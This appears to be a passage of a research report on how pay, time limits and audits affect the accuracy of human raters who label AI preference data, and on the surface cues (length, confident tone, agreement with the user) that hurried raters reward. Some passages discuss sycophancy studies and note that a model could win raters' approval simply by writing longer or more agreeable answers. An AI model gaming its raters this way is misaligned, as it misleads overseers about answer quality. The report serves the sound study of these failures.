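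A five-minute time cap on the contract with a $3 fee and a qL of $10 leaves four minutes for reading. Accuracy falls from 83% to 72%, and earnings fall from $8 an hour to about $2.40. The cap changes nothing on the contracts where not reading pays best, because those raters finish in a minute anyway. In this model, a cap only takes time away from raters who would have used it to read. The argument for caps is stronger under an hourly wage, where they limit idle time.

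If a vendor caps only the paid minutes per task, as Telus may, an hourly rater loses no pay by reading up to the limit. After that, each extra minute of reading delays the rater's next paid work, as it would under a piece rate.

A timer can also set a minimum time. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), a study of how people judge an AI model's explanations, participants could not answer until they had had time to read the explanation at 238 words a minute, plus ten seconds. They also gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one. With a minimum like this, raters can still skip the reading, but they gain nothing by it because they have to wait either way.

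A throughput quota also limits the time raters have for each task, but only on average. A quota of twelve comparisons an hour allows five minutes each, including the minute for opening and submitting. A rater who finishes six simple comparisons in two minutes each has eight minutes for each of the other six. An hourly or daily quota is therefore less restrictive than a cap on each task, provided that raters can tell the simple comparisons from the ones that only look simple.

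The formula also assumes that extra time improves a rater's judgment. *Counting on Consensus* supports this, reporting that tight deadlines lead to superficial judgments and may raise agreement between annotators for the wrong reasons. But in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people reviewing AI-suggested labels, the time annotators spent barely correlated with their accuracy. That result compares different people, and slow readers aren't necessarily careful, so finding out how the same person would do with less time takes an experiment.

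### Paying for what the vendor can count

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models a worker who divides attention among several tasks for an employer who can measure only part of the work. The burden on the worker depends only on total attention, so giving more to one task makes it harder to give any to the others. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate, α, for each unit of measured output.

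Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a renovation done with no attention to detail is worth nothing. They also suppose that people enjoy working up to a point and will do that much for a fixed wage. Under a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to favor speed over detail and will divide those hours however the owner asks. If the contract pays extra for speed, the contractor spends no time on detail, and the renovation finishes on time but is worthless. If the contract penalizes speed, the contractor ignores the schedule and works less. The best contract of this kind is therefore a fixed wage, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

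That result is stark because the unmeasured work is essential and the worker can switch freely between the two tasks. In a less extreme version of the model, the worker does some of both, and the best rate for the measured task has the same sign as

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ is the employer's gain from a little more measured effort, B₂ is the gain from a little more unmeasured effort, and the fraction is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. A rater's measured effort goes into finishing comparisons, and the unmeasured effort goes into checking them. Suppose a unit of speed is worth $2 to the developer and a unit of checking is worth $3. If the rater drops one unit of checking for each extra unit of speed, the result is 2 − 3 × 1 = −1, and any positive piece rate does harm. If the rater drops only half a unit, the result is 2 − 3 × 0.5 = +0.5,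 and a modest piece rate is worth having.

The theory also gives a reason to pay raters by the piece, since most of them work from home. An employer can direct attention to a job by rewarding it or by restricting whatever competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict more performance pay for work done at home, where restrictions are hard to enforce. Scale's screenshots of its contractors' screens are a way to restrict them remotely. But performance pay suits home working only to the extent that the employer can measure performance, and a count of finished comparisons measures little of what a developer wants.

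### Windshields and comparisons

Piece rates can work very well. When the Safelite Glass Corporation, whose workers install car windshields, switched to piece rates, output per worker rose by 44% and profits rose too (Lazear 2000, *Performance Pay and Productivity*).

Safelite's installers could have cut corners, but a badly fitted windshield soon causes trouble and the customer comes back, so customers did most of the auditing for free. The company knew who had done each job, and that installer had to fix a bad one without extra pay. In the formula, q was close to 1 and L was at least the time needed to redo the work.

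A vendor also knows which rater made each choice and could send a comparison back, but no customer comes back to complain about a bad one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes why bad preference ratings are hard to spot. Careful people can disagree about which answer is better, so a surprising choice need not be a mistake. Developers also mix each rater's choices with other raters' and often with AI-generated data, so nobody can trace a fault in the finished model back to one person.

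An expert could audit the choices instead. Liu and Wang's team calculated that, for three of the four preference datasets they examined, an expert would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 choices per rater to tell a fully committed rater from one who guesses on some comparisons, even under generous assumptions. For a rater who completes 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly check would mean redoing a large part of the work. The team points out that a company able to afford this could simply hire the experts as raters.

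A cheaper proposed check is to give raters some comparisons twice and see whether their choices match. This works in the proposal's model, where a careless rater chooses at random, but a rater who always picks the longer answer would match every time.

Gold questions bring rating closer to the Safelite arrangement. In a companion paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) advise choosing questions that have clear answers and look like ordinary work. They used a reward model to pick the comparisons with the clearest winners, and suggest having human experts filter the selection. In a test with 90 annotators, missing one of these questions was a better sign of poor work elsewhere than missing an obvious attention check, such as an instruction to select the first option.

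Gold questions chosen by a reward model's certainty can miss skimming. A reward model that has learned to favor long answers will be most certain about pairs in which the longer answer won, and raters who skim will pass a test made of such pairs. The test would catch them only if the correct answer looked worse in some of the pairs.

The payment rule matters as well. Under a common scheme, the rater earns a little for each gold question answered correctly. *Double or Nothing* (2014) shows that a worker who clicks at random under this scheme expects the same total payment no matter how many gold questions it is split across. If the rewards are multiplied together instead, the random clicker's expected payment shrinks exponentially as the number of gold questions grows. For example, if one wrong answer cancels the whole bonus, someone guessing on five two-way questions has a one in 32 chance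 of getting it. Liu and Cai's team add that raters adjust to any pass mark. As the number of gold questions grows and luck matters less, a rater can reduce their effort until their accuracy is just above the pass mark and still expect the bonus.

Most preference rating is therefore more like the renovation than the windshield, because the vendor can count the comparisons but doesn't measure most of the checking. Rating is closer to Safelite's conditions when an answer depends on a fact that a second person can look up, such as the date the Suez Canal opened, and the vendor pays somebody to do so.

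Lazear also tested whether piece rates would draw more able workers to Safelite. Piece rates should also change who works as a rater, but for the worse. At $3 a comparison and a qL of $0.50, a rater who guesses earns more than nine times as much as one who reads for nine minutes. Over time, the raters who read would tend to leave, and the vendor's records would show its average rater getting faster.

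### Pride, reputation and fatigue

The raters in the formula care only about money, but many real raters also care about being right. Most respondents to the union survey had skipped or escalated tasks they had too little time for, which suggests they weren't only maximizing earnings, since guessing is quicker. Pride in the work acts like an addition to qL, because a wrong choice hurts the rater's self-respect whether or not anyone audits it. At a $3 fee and a qL of $0.50, a rater would have to value each correct choice at about $4.70 before reading became worthwhile. Some may, particularly if the work interests them. *Counting on Consensus* warns, though, that relying heavily on money can displace motives such as curiosity, so a vendor that adds bonuses and penalties may lose some of the care its raters already took.

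Concern for their reputation could make raters read more carefully or less. Raters with good records may get better projects, and raters who want those projects have more to lose from a mistake than one docked fee. But if raters think speed gets them noticed, the same concern will make them hurry.

The formula also leaves out fatigue, so the fortieth comparison of the day counts the same as the first. *Counting on Consensus* reports that long sessions without breaks tire annotators and make their responses more variable. *When Reviews Disagree* limited its annotators to six hours a day for this reason. A tired rater learns less from each minute of reading and finds it more unpleasant, so a quick choice becomes more tempting at any rate of pay.

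*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews large-scale annotation work in which people faced violent material, high daily volumes and insecure contracts. It argues that such conditions could systematically shift preference ratings as well as slow people down. It offers no direct evidence of such a shift among preference raters, and calls for audits of their working conditions to find out.

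## What do experiments show about pay, time limits and accuracy?

The effort model predicts that raters read less when the fee for finishing outweighs the expected cost of a mistake. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction on people doing short paid jobs online, usually by randomly assigning each worker to a pay scheme or time limit and comparing the groups. Most of the jobs, such as labeling a photograph or finding spelling mistakes, were simpler than preference rating. Only one of the experiments below asked people to choose between two AI answers.

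### Paying more

In 2009, Mason and Watts published two experiments run on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for small payments. Workers who were paid more per task did more tasks, but no more accurately. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, because the better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more and so felt no more motivated than the others. If preference raters behaved the same way, a higher piece rate would get a vendor more comparisons but not more careful ones.

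In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) had 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread articles of 500 to 700 words, each with 20 spelling errors inserted by the researchers. All the workers had accepted the job for 50 cents. Some then learned that they would get another dollar whatever they did, and they found 1.3 more errors on average than those who got nothing extra. Tripling the pay therefore raised the share of errors found by 6.5 percentage points.

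Ho and colleagues favor fear of rejection as the explanation. A Mechanical Turk customer can reject a piece of work, which leaves the worker unpaid and lowers the approval rating that other customers use to screen applicants. To test this, the researchers promised some workers the base payment for finding just one error, and placed the first error in the opening lines. With the promise, workers on the basic fee found 1.5 fewer errors, and those getting the extra dollar found 1.3 fewer.

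In the effort model, the promise removes most of L, the cost of a mistake, while the extra dollar raises it. So the experiment supports the case in which higher pay alone protects careful reading. By some accounts, spammers in Scale's Bulba Experts program often got paid, so their situation was closer to that of the workers with the promise.

Gratitude for an unexpected dollar could have produced the same result, so Ho and colleagues tested for it with another task. They invited 800 workers to judge whether the pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. Workers who were promised $1.50 in advance and workers who got a surprise dollar on top of a 50-cent fee both gave more correct answers than workers paid only 50 cents. The first two groups did not differ significantly.

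Ho and colleagues think earlier experiments missed the effect because of how they were designed. Some used tasks so easy that workers did them well whatever the pay. Others gave instructions that may have made clear what would be good enough, so workers had less reason to worry about rejection. This is plausible, but Ho and colleagues did not rerun the earlier experiments to check. Many raters do have to guess what is good enough, since few respondents to the union survey were completely clear about the standards they had to meet.

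Changes in pay may matter more than the level of pay. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, describes an experiment in which workers did better when their pay rose partway through a session and worse when it fell. The contractors who told reporters about pay cuts at Scale in 2025 faced a similar situation over months, and an experiment within one session can't show how long the drop in quality lasts.

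### Paying for accuracy

An accuracy bonus costs less than a raise because the employer pays it only for good work. In the proofreading experiment, a third group could earn the extra dollar by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers found. This group did as well as the group that got the dollar unconditionally, and cost an average of 97 cents a person instead of $1.50. On the picture task, a dollar bonus for getting 80% of the pairs right beat every other scheme, including the flat $1.50.

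The bonus has to be large enough to notice. When Ho and colleagues offered 5 cents, 50 cents or a dollar for finding 75% of the errors, the 5-cent bonus made little or no difference, and raising the bonus from 50 cents to a dollar helped less than raising it from 5 cents to 50. They use this to explain a disappointing result by Shaw, Horton and Chen, who offered accuracy bonuses of 3 cents on a base of 30 cents. A tiny bonus may even lower accuracy. In an older experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, students answered fewer IQ questions correctly when offered a very small reward than when offered none.

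The threshold for earning a bonus also matters. Bonuses for finding 25% or 75% of the errors raised the average number found by 1.1 and 1.2, though the gain at 25% was not quite statistically significant. A bonus for finding all of them brought no clear improvement, possibly because some workers gave up. One GlobalLogic worker described a 97% accuracy requirement, which could discourage raters in the same way.

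Another group had to find five errors, which is 25% of the 20 in each article. But the workers did not know the total, and those with the 25% target found 1.9 more errors. The five-error group read just as far down the page, so they seem to have read less closely. This fits the earlier prediction that raters cut their effort to just above a pass mark, and it suggests that a low mark does more harm when raters know exactly what it is.

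Bonuses had little or no effect on two other tasks. When 220 workers copied out handwritten text, those without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, so there was little left to improve. When 400 workers transcribed five-second recordings of people with heavy accents, those without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right, but bonuses at three different pass marks made no difference, apparently because workers either understood the accent or didn't. Workers who spent longer on these two tasks did no better, whereas each extra minute went with 0.42 more errors found in proofreading and 0.17 more correct picture pairs. Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus helps only when more effort produces better work. They advise employers to try a task at fixed pay first and see whether slower workers do better.

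Extra effort helps with some preference comparisons more than others. Anyone can look up when the Suez Canal opened, so a rater who tries harder will probably choose better. A rater who knows no chemistry is closer to a worker listening to an accent they can't follow. A bonus would not help them judge a chemistry answer much better, so the vendor would need a different rater.

Clear instructions can improve accuracy more than bonus pay. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, had 307 people each label 100 photographs of building entrances as accessible to wheelchair users or not. One group got only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Another got detailed rules, such as that a step of up to 2 centimeters is acceptable and a ramp must have a handrail. The researchers offered half the workers in each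 group a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct.

People with the detailed rules got 85.6% of the labels right, compared with 74.9% for those with the general standard, and took about 15% longer per image. The bonus raised accuracy much less, from 78.2% to 80.1%, although people spent 27% longer on each image (3.14 seconds instead of 2.47). The bonus made a significant difference only for the group with the detailed rules. Extra time also helped that group most, probably because they knew what to look for.

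The researchers scored everyone against the detailed rules, which exaggerates the benefit of having them. Someone with only the general standard could not know that a ramp without a handrail counted as inaccessible. Part of the gain therefore came from seeing the scoring criteria, as it would for raters whose reviewers score them against guidelines. The finding is compatible with Ho and colleagues' result with the pass marks, because people learned from the rules what a correct label was and from the five-error target how little work would earn the bonus.

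Employers who don't have an answer key sometimes pay workers for agreeing with one another. Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 ways of motivating Mechanical Turk workers, and Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) quotes their summary of the results. Workers under two schemes stood out, averaging almost half a correct answer more than the control group's 2.08. One scheme penalized workers who disagreed with others. The other, "Bayesian Truth Serum", asks people to predict how others will answer and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

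Paying raters to agree with each other improves accuracy if the easiest way to agree is to be right. Hurried raters may find it easier to agree by picking the answer that looks better, since they can all see which one that is. A penalty for disagreement would then fall on a rater who checked a fact, such as a date, and chose the other answer.

In the one experiment on preference comparisons, Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of gold questions for checking raters, using 90 people. Each person made nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. In each comparison, they chose the safer of two answers to a risky request. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay for getting both gold questions right.

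For 45 people, the gold questions looked like all the others. Those who passed got 92.2% of the other seven comparisons right, and those who failed got 81.1%. For the other 45, the gold questions stated which answer to select, and the scores were 90.3% and 83.3%. The hidden questions separated careful raters from careless ones by about four points more, but seven comparisons per person is too few to rule out chance.

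The experiment can't show that a bonus makes raters more accurate, because the researchers offered it to everybody. They also didn't report how long people took. Raters could judge many of the comparisons by skimming. In one example, a user asks how to smuggle weapons across a border. One answer suggests hiding them in a car exhaust, and the other advises leaving them at home. A rater could tell which was safer from a sentence or two, so even people who read very little could score well.

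### Paying by the piece or by the minute

Mason and Watts also compared a piece rate with what they called a quota, which paid workers only after they finished a whole bundle of tasks. The quota produced better work for less money. It set no time limit, so the result does not support the throughput quotas that vendors use.

Mao and colleagues ran the most direct test of piece rates against pay for time. They used a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers search for planets around distant stars. Each task shows a graph of one star's brightness over about 35 days, and the volunteer marks the brief dips that occur when a planet passes in front of it. Some graphs contained simulated planets, so the researchers knew the right answers.

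The researchers gave graphs to 356 Mechanical Turk workers and paid one group by the graph, one by the minute and one for each dip they marked. They had run a pilot to find rates that would give the three groups similar hourly earnings. Nobody's pay depended on accuracy.

| Payment | Seconds per graph | Marked dips that were real | Real dips found | Earnings per hour | Cost per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
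| 3.31 cents per graph | 21 | 66.0% | 45.4% | $5.58 | 3.3 cents |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | 71.3% | 49.7% | $4.80 | 4.6 cents |
| 1.97 cents per dip marked | 28 | 63.5% | 48.5% | $4.80 | 3.7 cents |

Workers paid by the minute took over 60% longer on each graph than those paid by the graph. This was partly because they were inactive for about 15% of the time, compared with 10% for workers paid by the graph. Excluding idle time, workers paid by the minute still spent about 50% longer on each graph. The share of their marks that were correct was about five percentage points higher, and the share of real dips they found was about four points higher. Paying by the minute cost 40% more per graph. On the hardest graphs, workers paid by the graph missed more planets than any other group.

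These results go in the direction that the effort model predicts, but the piece-rate workers were more careful than it implies. The model predicts that workers who face no penalty for mistakes will click straight through. These workers spent 21 seconds, though the software would have let them move on after five. Many said they stopped early because they were unsure they were doing the job well. Some feared rejection, and others worried about giving the researchers bad data. Vendors who pay by the piece and rarely check may still get some careful work from workers with these concerns.

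The software also stopped the task after three minutes without activity, which limited how much anyone paid by the hour could earn by idling. A vendor without this control might pay for more idle time than the experiment suggests.

The workers paid per dip marked about 40% more dips than either of the other groups, and a smaller share of those dips were real. Mao and colleagues had suggested that such workers might "see" more planets without meaning to cheat. Their result lends some support to the worry about the Outlier project that paid contractors only if they got a model to misbehave, since people paid for finding something tend to find more of it.

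A hurried worker can miss something visible in a star's graph or a long answer. But the graph has nothing like a confident tone that could persuade the worker to make the wrong choice. A hurried preference rater may therefore make a different kind of mistake from the planet hunters, who mostly missed things.

### Limiting the time

*Counting on Consensus* recommends against tight time limits. Its discussion of pay and timing cites three studies that seem relevant, but only one measured how a time limit affects accuracy.

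In 2023, Salminen and colleagues showed that employers who set flat-rate pay by estimating a task's duration from a pilot can get the duration badly wrong, according to *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2024). In one case the employer paid 168% more than it would have using actual times, and in another, workers got 16% less than the intended minimum wage. This is evidence about pay, and the same error could occur with vendors' "average estimated times". Schlicher and colleagues' 2021 study concerns crowdworkers' physical health.

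In the third study, which they ran themselves, Lim and colleagues trained 30 people to recognize ten dog breeds and then showed each person 250 photographs. Each photograph vanished after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, depending on the group, and people then had unlimited time to answer. Average accuracy was 88.3% at 0.1 seconds, 97.8% at 1 second and 96.0% at 2.5 seconds. The slight drop at 2.5 seconds may reflect boredom, since four people in that group complained of having to wait.

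*Counting on Consensus* cites this study as evidence that strict viewing limits reduce both performance and satisfaction. The performance results support this for two of the three limits. The groups with the shortest and longest limits did worse than people in an earlier project who had labeled images with no limit, while the one-second group did about as well. The comparison is rough because the earlier project used easier categories, such as frogs and trucks. Lim and colleagues concluded that workers preferred shorter limits, which contradicts the claim about satisfaction, but they relied on a general mood questionnaire and had only ten people per group.

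Lim and colleagues also reanalyzed the earlier project's data. Of its 2,571 participants, 2,425 took longer on average over the images they got wrong than over those they got right. This is compatible with Ho and colleagues' finding that slower proofreaders did better, because Ho and colleagues compared different people doing the same job, while Lim and colleagues compared each person's easy and hard images. People slow down when an item is difficult, and they often still get it wrong. A vendor that flags slow comparisons will therefore mostly flag hard ones.

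In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers read documents and judge whether they were relevant to a topic, which is closer to a rater's work. Each document was taken away when time ran out. The time limits improved quality, measured by agreement with editors' judgments, and the best results came at 25 to 30 seconds per document.

At 240 words a minute, people could read 100 to 120 words within the time limit. People can often tell what a document is about from its title and first paragraph, so the limit may have done little harm and kept their attention from wandering. Lim and colleagues cite a similar finding that shorter limits on online searches reduced distracted browsing without making people worse at searching. But when a rater compares two long answers, a wrong date could be anywhere in them, and the rater has to leave the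 page to check it. *Counting on Consensus* reports that time pressure makes people explore less when they are uncertain, so it may also make raters less likely to look up a date.

The results are easier to reconcile if mild time pressure helps and severe pressure hurts. Lim and colleagues mention a study of students that found this pattern in reading comprehension. A second was more than enough to recognize a dog, and half a minute was enough to see what a document was about. Judging by reading speeds, three minutes for a thousand words is probably severe pressure. A later section covers the experiment that gave people three or ten minutes to judge AI answers.

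Lim and colleagues, who favor time limits, recommend letting workers submit early, testing limits beforehand and never letting a task expire unpaid. A former worker said tasks did expire unpaid on some Outlier projects. Lim and colleagues also warn that a limit of several minutes on a long document could keep workers at the screen with no chance to take a break.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

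Nearly all of these experiments measured average accuracy, which doesn't determine how easily a model can exploit a group of raters. Suppose two groups each choose the better answer in 80% of comparisons. The first group makes its mistakes at random. The second always chooses the longer answer, which is the better one in 80% of pairs.

If five people from the first group rate each pair, the majority will be right 94% of the time. Raters in the second group all make the same mistakes, so a majority of five will still be right only 80% of the time. A model could win the second group's approval every time by writing the longer answer. It couldn't exploit the first group's mistakes this way, so shared mistakes matter more in training, as a later section explains.

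Lim and colleagues worried that people in a hurry might use the same mental shortcut and arrive at the same wrong answer. But voting worked well in their data. They accepted a label only if at least two of three people chose it, and 99.6% of the accepted labels were correct even when people had seen the dog for only a tenth of a second. However, they had to discard 89 of the 250 images because no two people agreed on them.

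Majority voting will not correct errors in preference ratings as easily. When raters choose among ten dog breeds, two who guess wrong will often pick different breeds, and their disagreement shows that the image is hard. A preference comparison has only two answers, so any two raters who are wrong have picked the same one. If three raters were each right 88.3% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right on about 96% of comparisons.

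Some of the experiments found that mistakes leaned in one direction. In Laux and colleagues' study, people given only the general standard approved about 40% of the entrances that were not accessible, but rejected at most 14% of those that were. Their average accuracy of 74.9% does not show this difference. With detailed rules, people approved only 24% of the inaccessible entrances, so the rules reduced the bias toward approval as well as the total number of mistakes.

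The planet-hunting experiment shows that pay can change the kind of mistakes people make while hardly changing their accuracy. Among people paid per graph, 66.0% of marks were correct, compared with 63.5% among people paid per dip. But those paid per dip marked far more dips and missed fewer of the real ones. Judged only by the share of correct marks, the two pay schemes would seem to have nearly the same effect.

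None of the experiments described here scored raters separately on pairs in which the better answer looks worse, so they can't show whether a pay scheme makes raters easier to exploit.

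## Which surface cues do raters reward when they do not check?

Raters who don't check the answers choose between them based on what they can see quickly. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a project on predicting individual raters' choices, timed two sets of preference judgments, with 21 evaluators judging 100 items in each. They took just under a minute per item on average, not counting idle pauses. Explaining a judgment out loud afterwards took about five minutes.

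De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, tracked which words raters read by blurring the text of 1,000 comparisons and having 300 paid raters uncover it with a mouse. The raters paused on only 55% of the words in the answers. This overstates how much they skipped, since readers don't pause on every common word like "the". But the skipped words clustered toward the end of each answer, and raters skipped more of the answer they rejected. They are therefore more likely to miss a mistake in the last paragraph than one in the first, but they can see an answer's length without reading it.

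Length is one of six cues that raters can notice in seconds. The entries in this table are estimates, not measurements.

| Cue | To notice it, a rater has to | To check what it suggests, a rater has to |
|---|---|---|
| Length | glance at the screen | read both answers and decide whether the extra text helps |
| Formatting | glance at the screen | read what is under the headings |
| Confident tone | read a few sentences | look up the claims |
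| Fluency | read a few sentences | follow the argument and test each step |
| Agreement with the user | read the user's message and the start of the answer | find out whether the user is right |
| Citations and figures | glance at the screen | open each source and find the passage or number |

Raters of summaries may also reward copying from the original text, which a later section covers.

### Length

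*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer answer won in existing data. It won 55.7% of the time in human ratings from WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering project, and 59.6% of the time among technical answers on Stack Exchange, where visitors' upvotes decided the winner. Chance would give 50%, so both groups favored length only mildly, and the unpaid visitors favored it at least as much as the WebGPT raters. The reward model trained on the WebGPT ratings followed length much more closely, for reasons the next section explains.

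Longer answers may also be better, and these counts can't separate length from quality. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to doing so with 51 practicing lawyers. The researchers instructed an AI model to write documents at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, and the lawyers chose the better one 66.9% of the time.

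The researchers then had the model write a new version of the weaker document that was longer than the better one by about as much as the original had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again with the new versions. They chose the better document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

Yang and colleagues split the lawyers' original advantage over guessing into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q. If reversing the lengths reverses L and leaves Q alone, then

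0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L
0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about two-thirds of the advantage was associated with length. With only twelve lawyers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 94%. The new versions may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case some of L is a reasonable response to better work. In the original comparisons, the size of the length gap hardly mattered. The lawyers chose the better document 64% of the time when the gap was under about 340 words and 66% when it was over 960. They may have noticed which document was longer but not cared much about the size of the gap.

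### Confident tone and fluency

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed AI models to answer the same kinds of prompt in different styles, such as cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | The authors found a factual error in |
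|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Authoritative answers had the most errors of the three tones, but crowdworkers flagged the fewest errors in them. Cautious answers had fewer errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers flagged more of them. The authors accept that their own checks are not strictly unbiased, because the checkers knew what the study was about. That bias is probably too small to explain the gap between their error count and the crowdworkers' for authoritative answers, which was roughly eleven to one.

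Hosking and colleagues paid raters 60 pence for each pair of answers they marked for errors. Median earnings were over £13 an hour, so the typical rater spent less than two minutes and 46 seconds on each pair. In that time, they were told to look for seven kinds of error in both answers and to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the pay rate was the same for every style, so the experiment can't show whether slower raters would have given less weight to tone.

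These raters were paying some attention. In a similar experiment by the same team, some pairs included an answer to a different prompt, and raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time. A vendor using such pairs as gold questions would have passed nearly everyone. Raters also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They seem to have found more faults in an answer once they had decided it was bad.

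When a separate group scored overall quality, the scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match) and with complexity of language (0.53). Raters might instead perceive good answers as more assertive. Scores also rose with length until answers became repetitive. In the earlier experiment, a factual error lowered an answer's overall score much less than a refusal did, and a refusal is obvious from the first line.

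Correct grammar and spelling have probably stopped being useful cues. Fewer than 1% of the answers in that experiment had grammar or spelling faults, so good and bad answers were equally fluent. Complex language had little effect on how many errors crowdworkers reported, though the authors themselves found fewer errors in the complex answers than in the simple ones.

Articulate writing can hide mistakes from people who know the subject. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, had 12 participants compare ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers from Stack Overflow. Programming answers are among the easiest to check, because a rater can run the code, but the participants overlooked wrong information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. The researchers attribute this to how comprehensive and well written the answers were. Participants preferred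 the human answer about two-thirds of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's, it was wrong in 77% of cases, although that figure depends partly on how many wrong answers the researchers showed them.

### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose between answers. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

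The same team also showed crowdworkers a user's mistaken belief and two answers, one that explained the mistake and one that convincingly agreed with it. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers didn't let them look anything up, so their choices show what raters do when they can't check.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, repeated the exercise on HH-RLHF and two other datasets, with an AI grader that also judged whether the user was right. One dataset came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where unpaid visitors enter a prompt and vote between two models' answers. The other, Community Alignment, came from annotators in five countries. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer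 did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| Comparisons | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (unpaid voters) | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User right about a fact | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User wrong on a moral or personal matter | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the remaining preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. These results weaken the idea that raters generally reward flattery. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favored agreement with users who were in the wrong about a moral or personal matter. Arena voters usually wrote the message themselves, so the model is approving their own conduct, whereas crowdworkers judge answers as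 part of a job.

### Formatting, citations and figures

The evidence on formatting is thinner. In the programming study, five of the 12 participants said that an answer's appearance, such as its highlighting and colors, affected their choice. Since 2024, Chatbot Arena has published a ranking that adjusts for the length of answers and their use of headings, lists and bold text, which noticeably changes some models' positions. Good formatting also helps readers, so a vote for a well-organized answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

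Raters who don't check are probably especially likely to reward citations and precise figures, because these suggest that someone has already checked the answer. In the Suez Canal example, the wrong date, "17 November 1867", looks as precise as the correct one. Several of the programmers asked for links to official documentation so that they could verify answers more easily, but links help only if raters open them.

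*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with sufficient time judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources better than people who were short of time. Even with sufficient time, people scored only 44% on trustworthiness without AI help, and 34% when they could use an AI model throughout. This suggests that a rater with three minutes would struggle to tell a good source from a bad one, though the experiment did not measure whether citations persuaded people.

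### Does hurrying make the cues count for more?

Raters might follow these cues because they are hurried, or because they like long, confident and agreeable answers. If hurry is the cause, a cue should lose influence when raters take longer or read more. A study could test this by giving the same comparisons to two groups of raters, one with, say, two minutes and the other with ten, and measuring how much each group favored the longer answer. Very few studies have done anything similar.

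In the closest study, *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) recruited people at $12 an hour and randomly assigned them to read pairs of answers or hear them spoken. Listeners couldn't skim because they had to play each answer in full before they could skip around. They took 136 seconds per item on average, compared with 79 for readers.

Readers and listeners both rated longer answers higher, but length made less difference to listeners. The increase in length that raised a reader's rating by 4.92 points out of 100 raised a listener's by 3.52. The difference was only just statistically significant. In a smaller follow-up in which people also heard the earlier conversation, length had almost no effect.

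This is the best evidence that skimming adds to the preference for length, but listening to an answer differs from reading it in other ways. Listeners can't see at a glance which answer is longer, for example, and they may find a long recording more tiresome than a long page. Most of the preference remained when people listened, but hearing every word of an answer isn't the same as checking it.

In the mouse-tracking study, raters who agreed with each other had paused on 58% of the words, and raters who disagreed had paused on 57%. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality. But agreement doesn't show that the ratings are good, since the skimmers in the canal example would agree with each other too.

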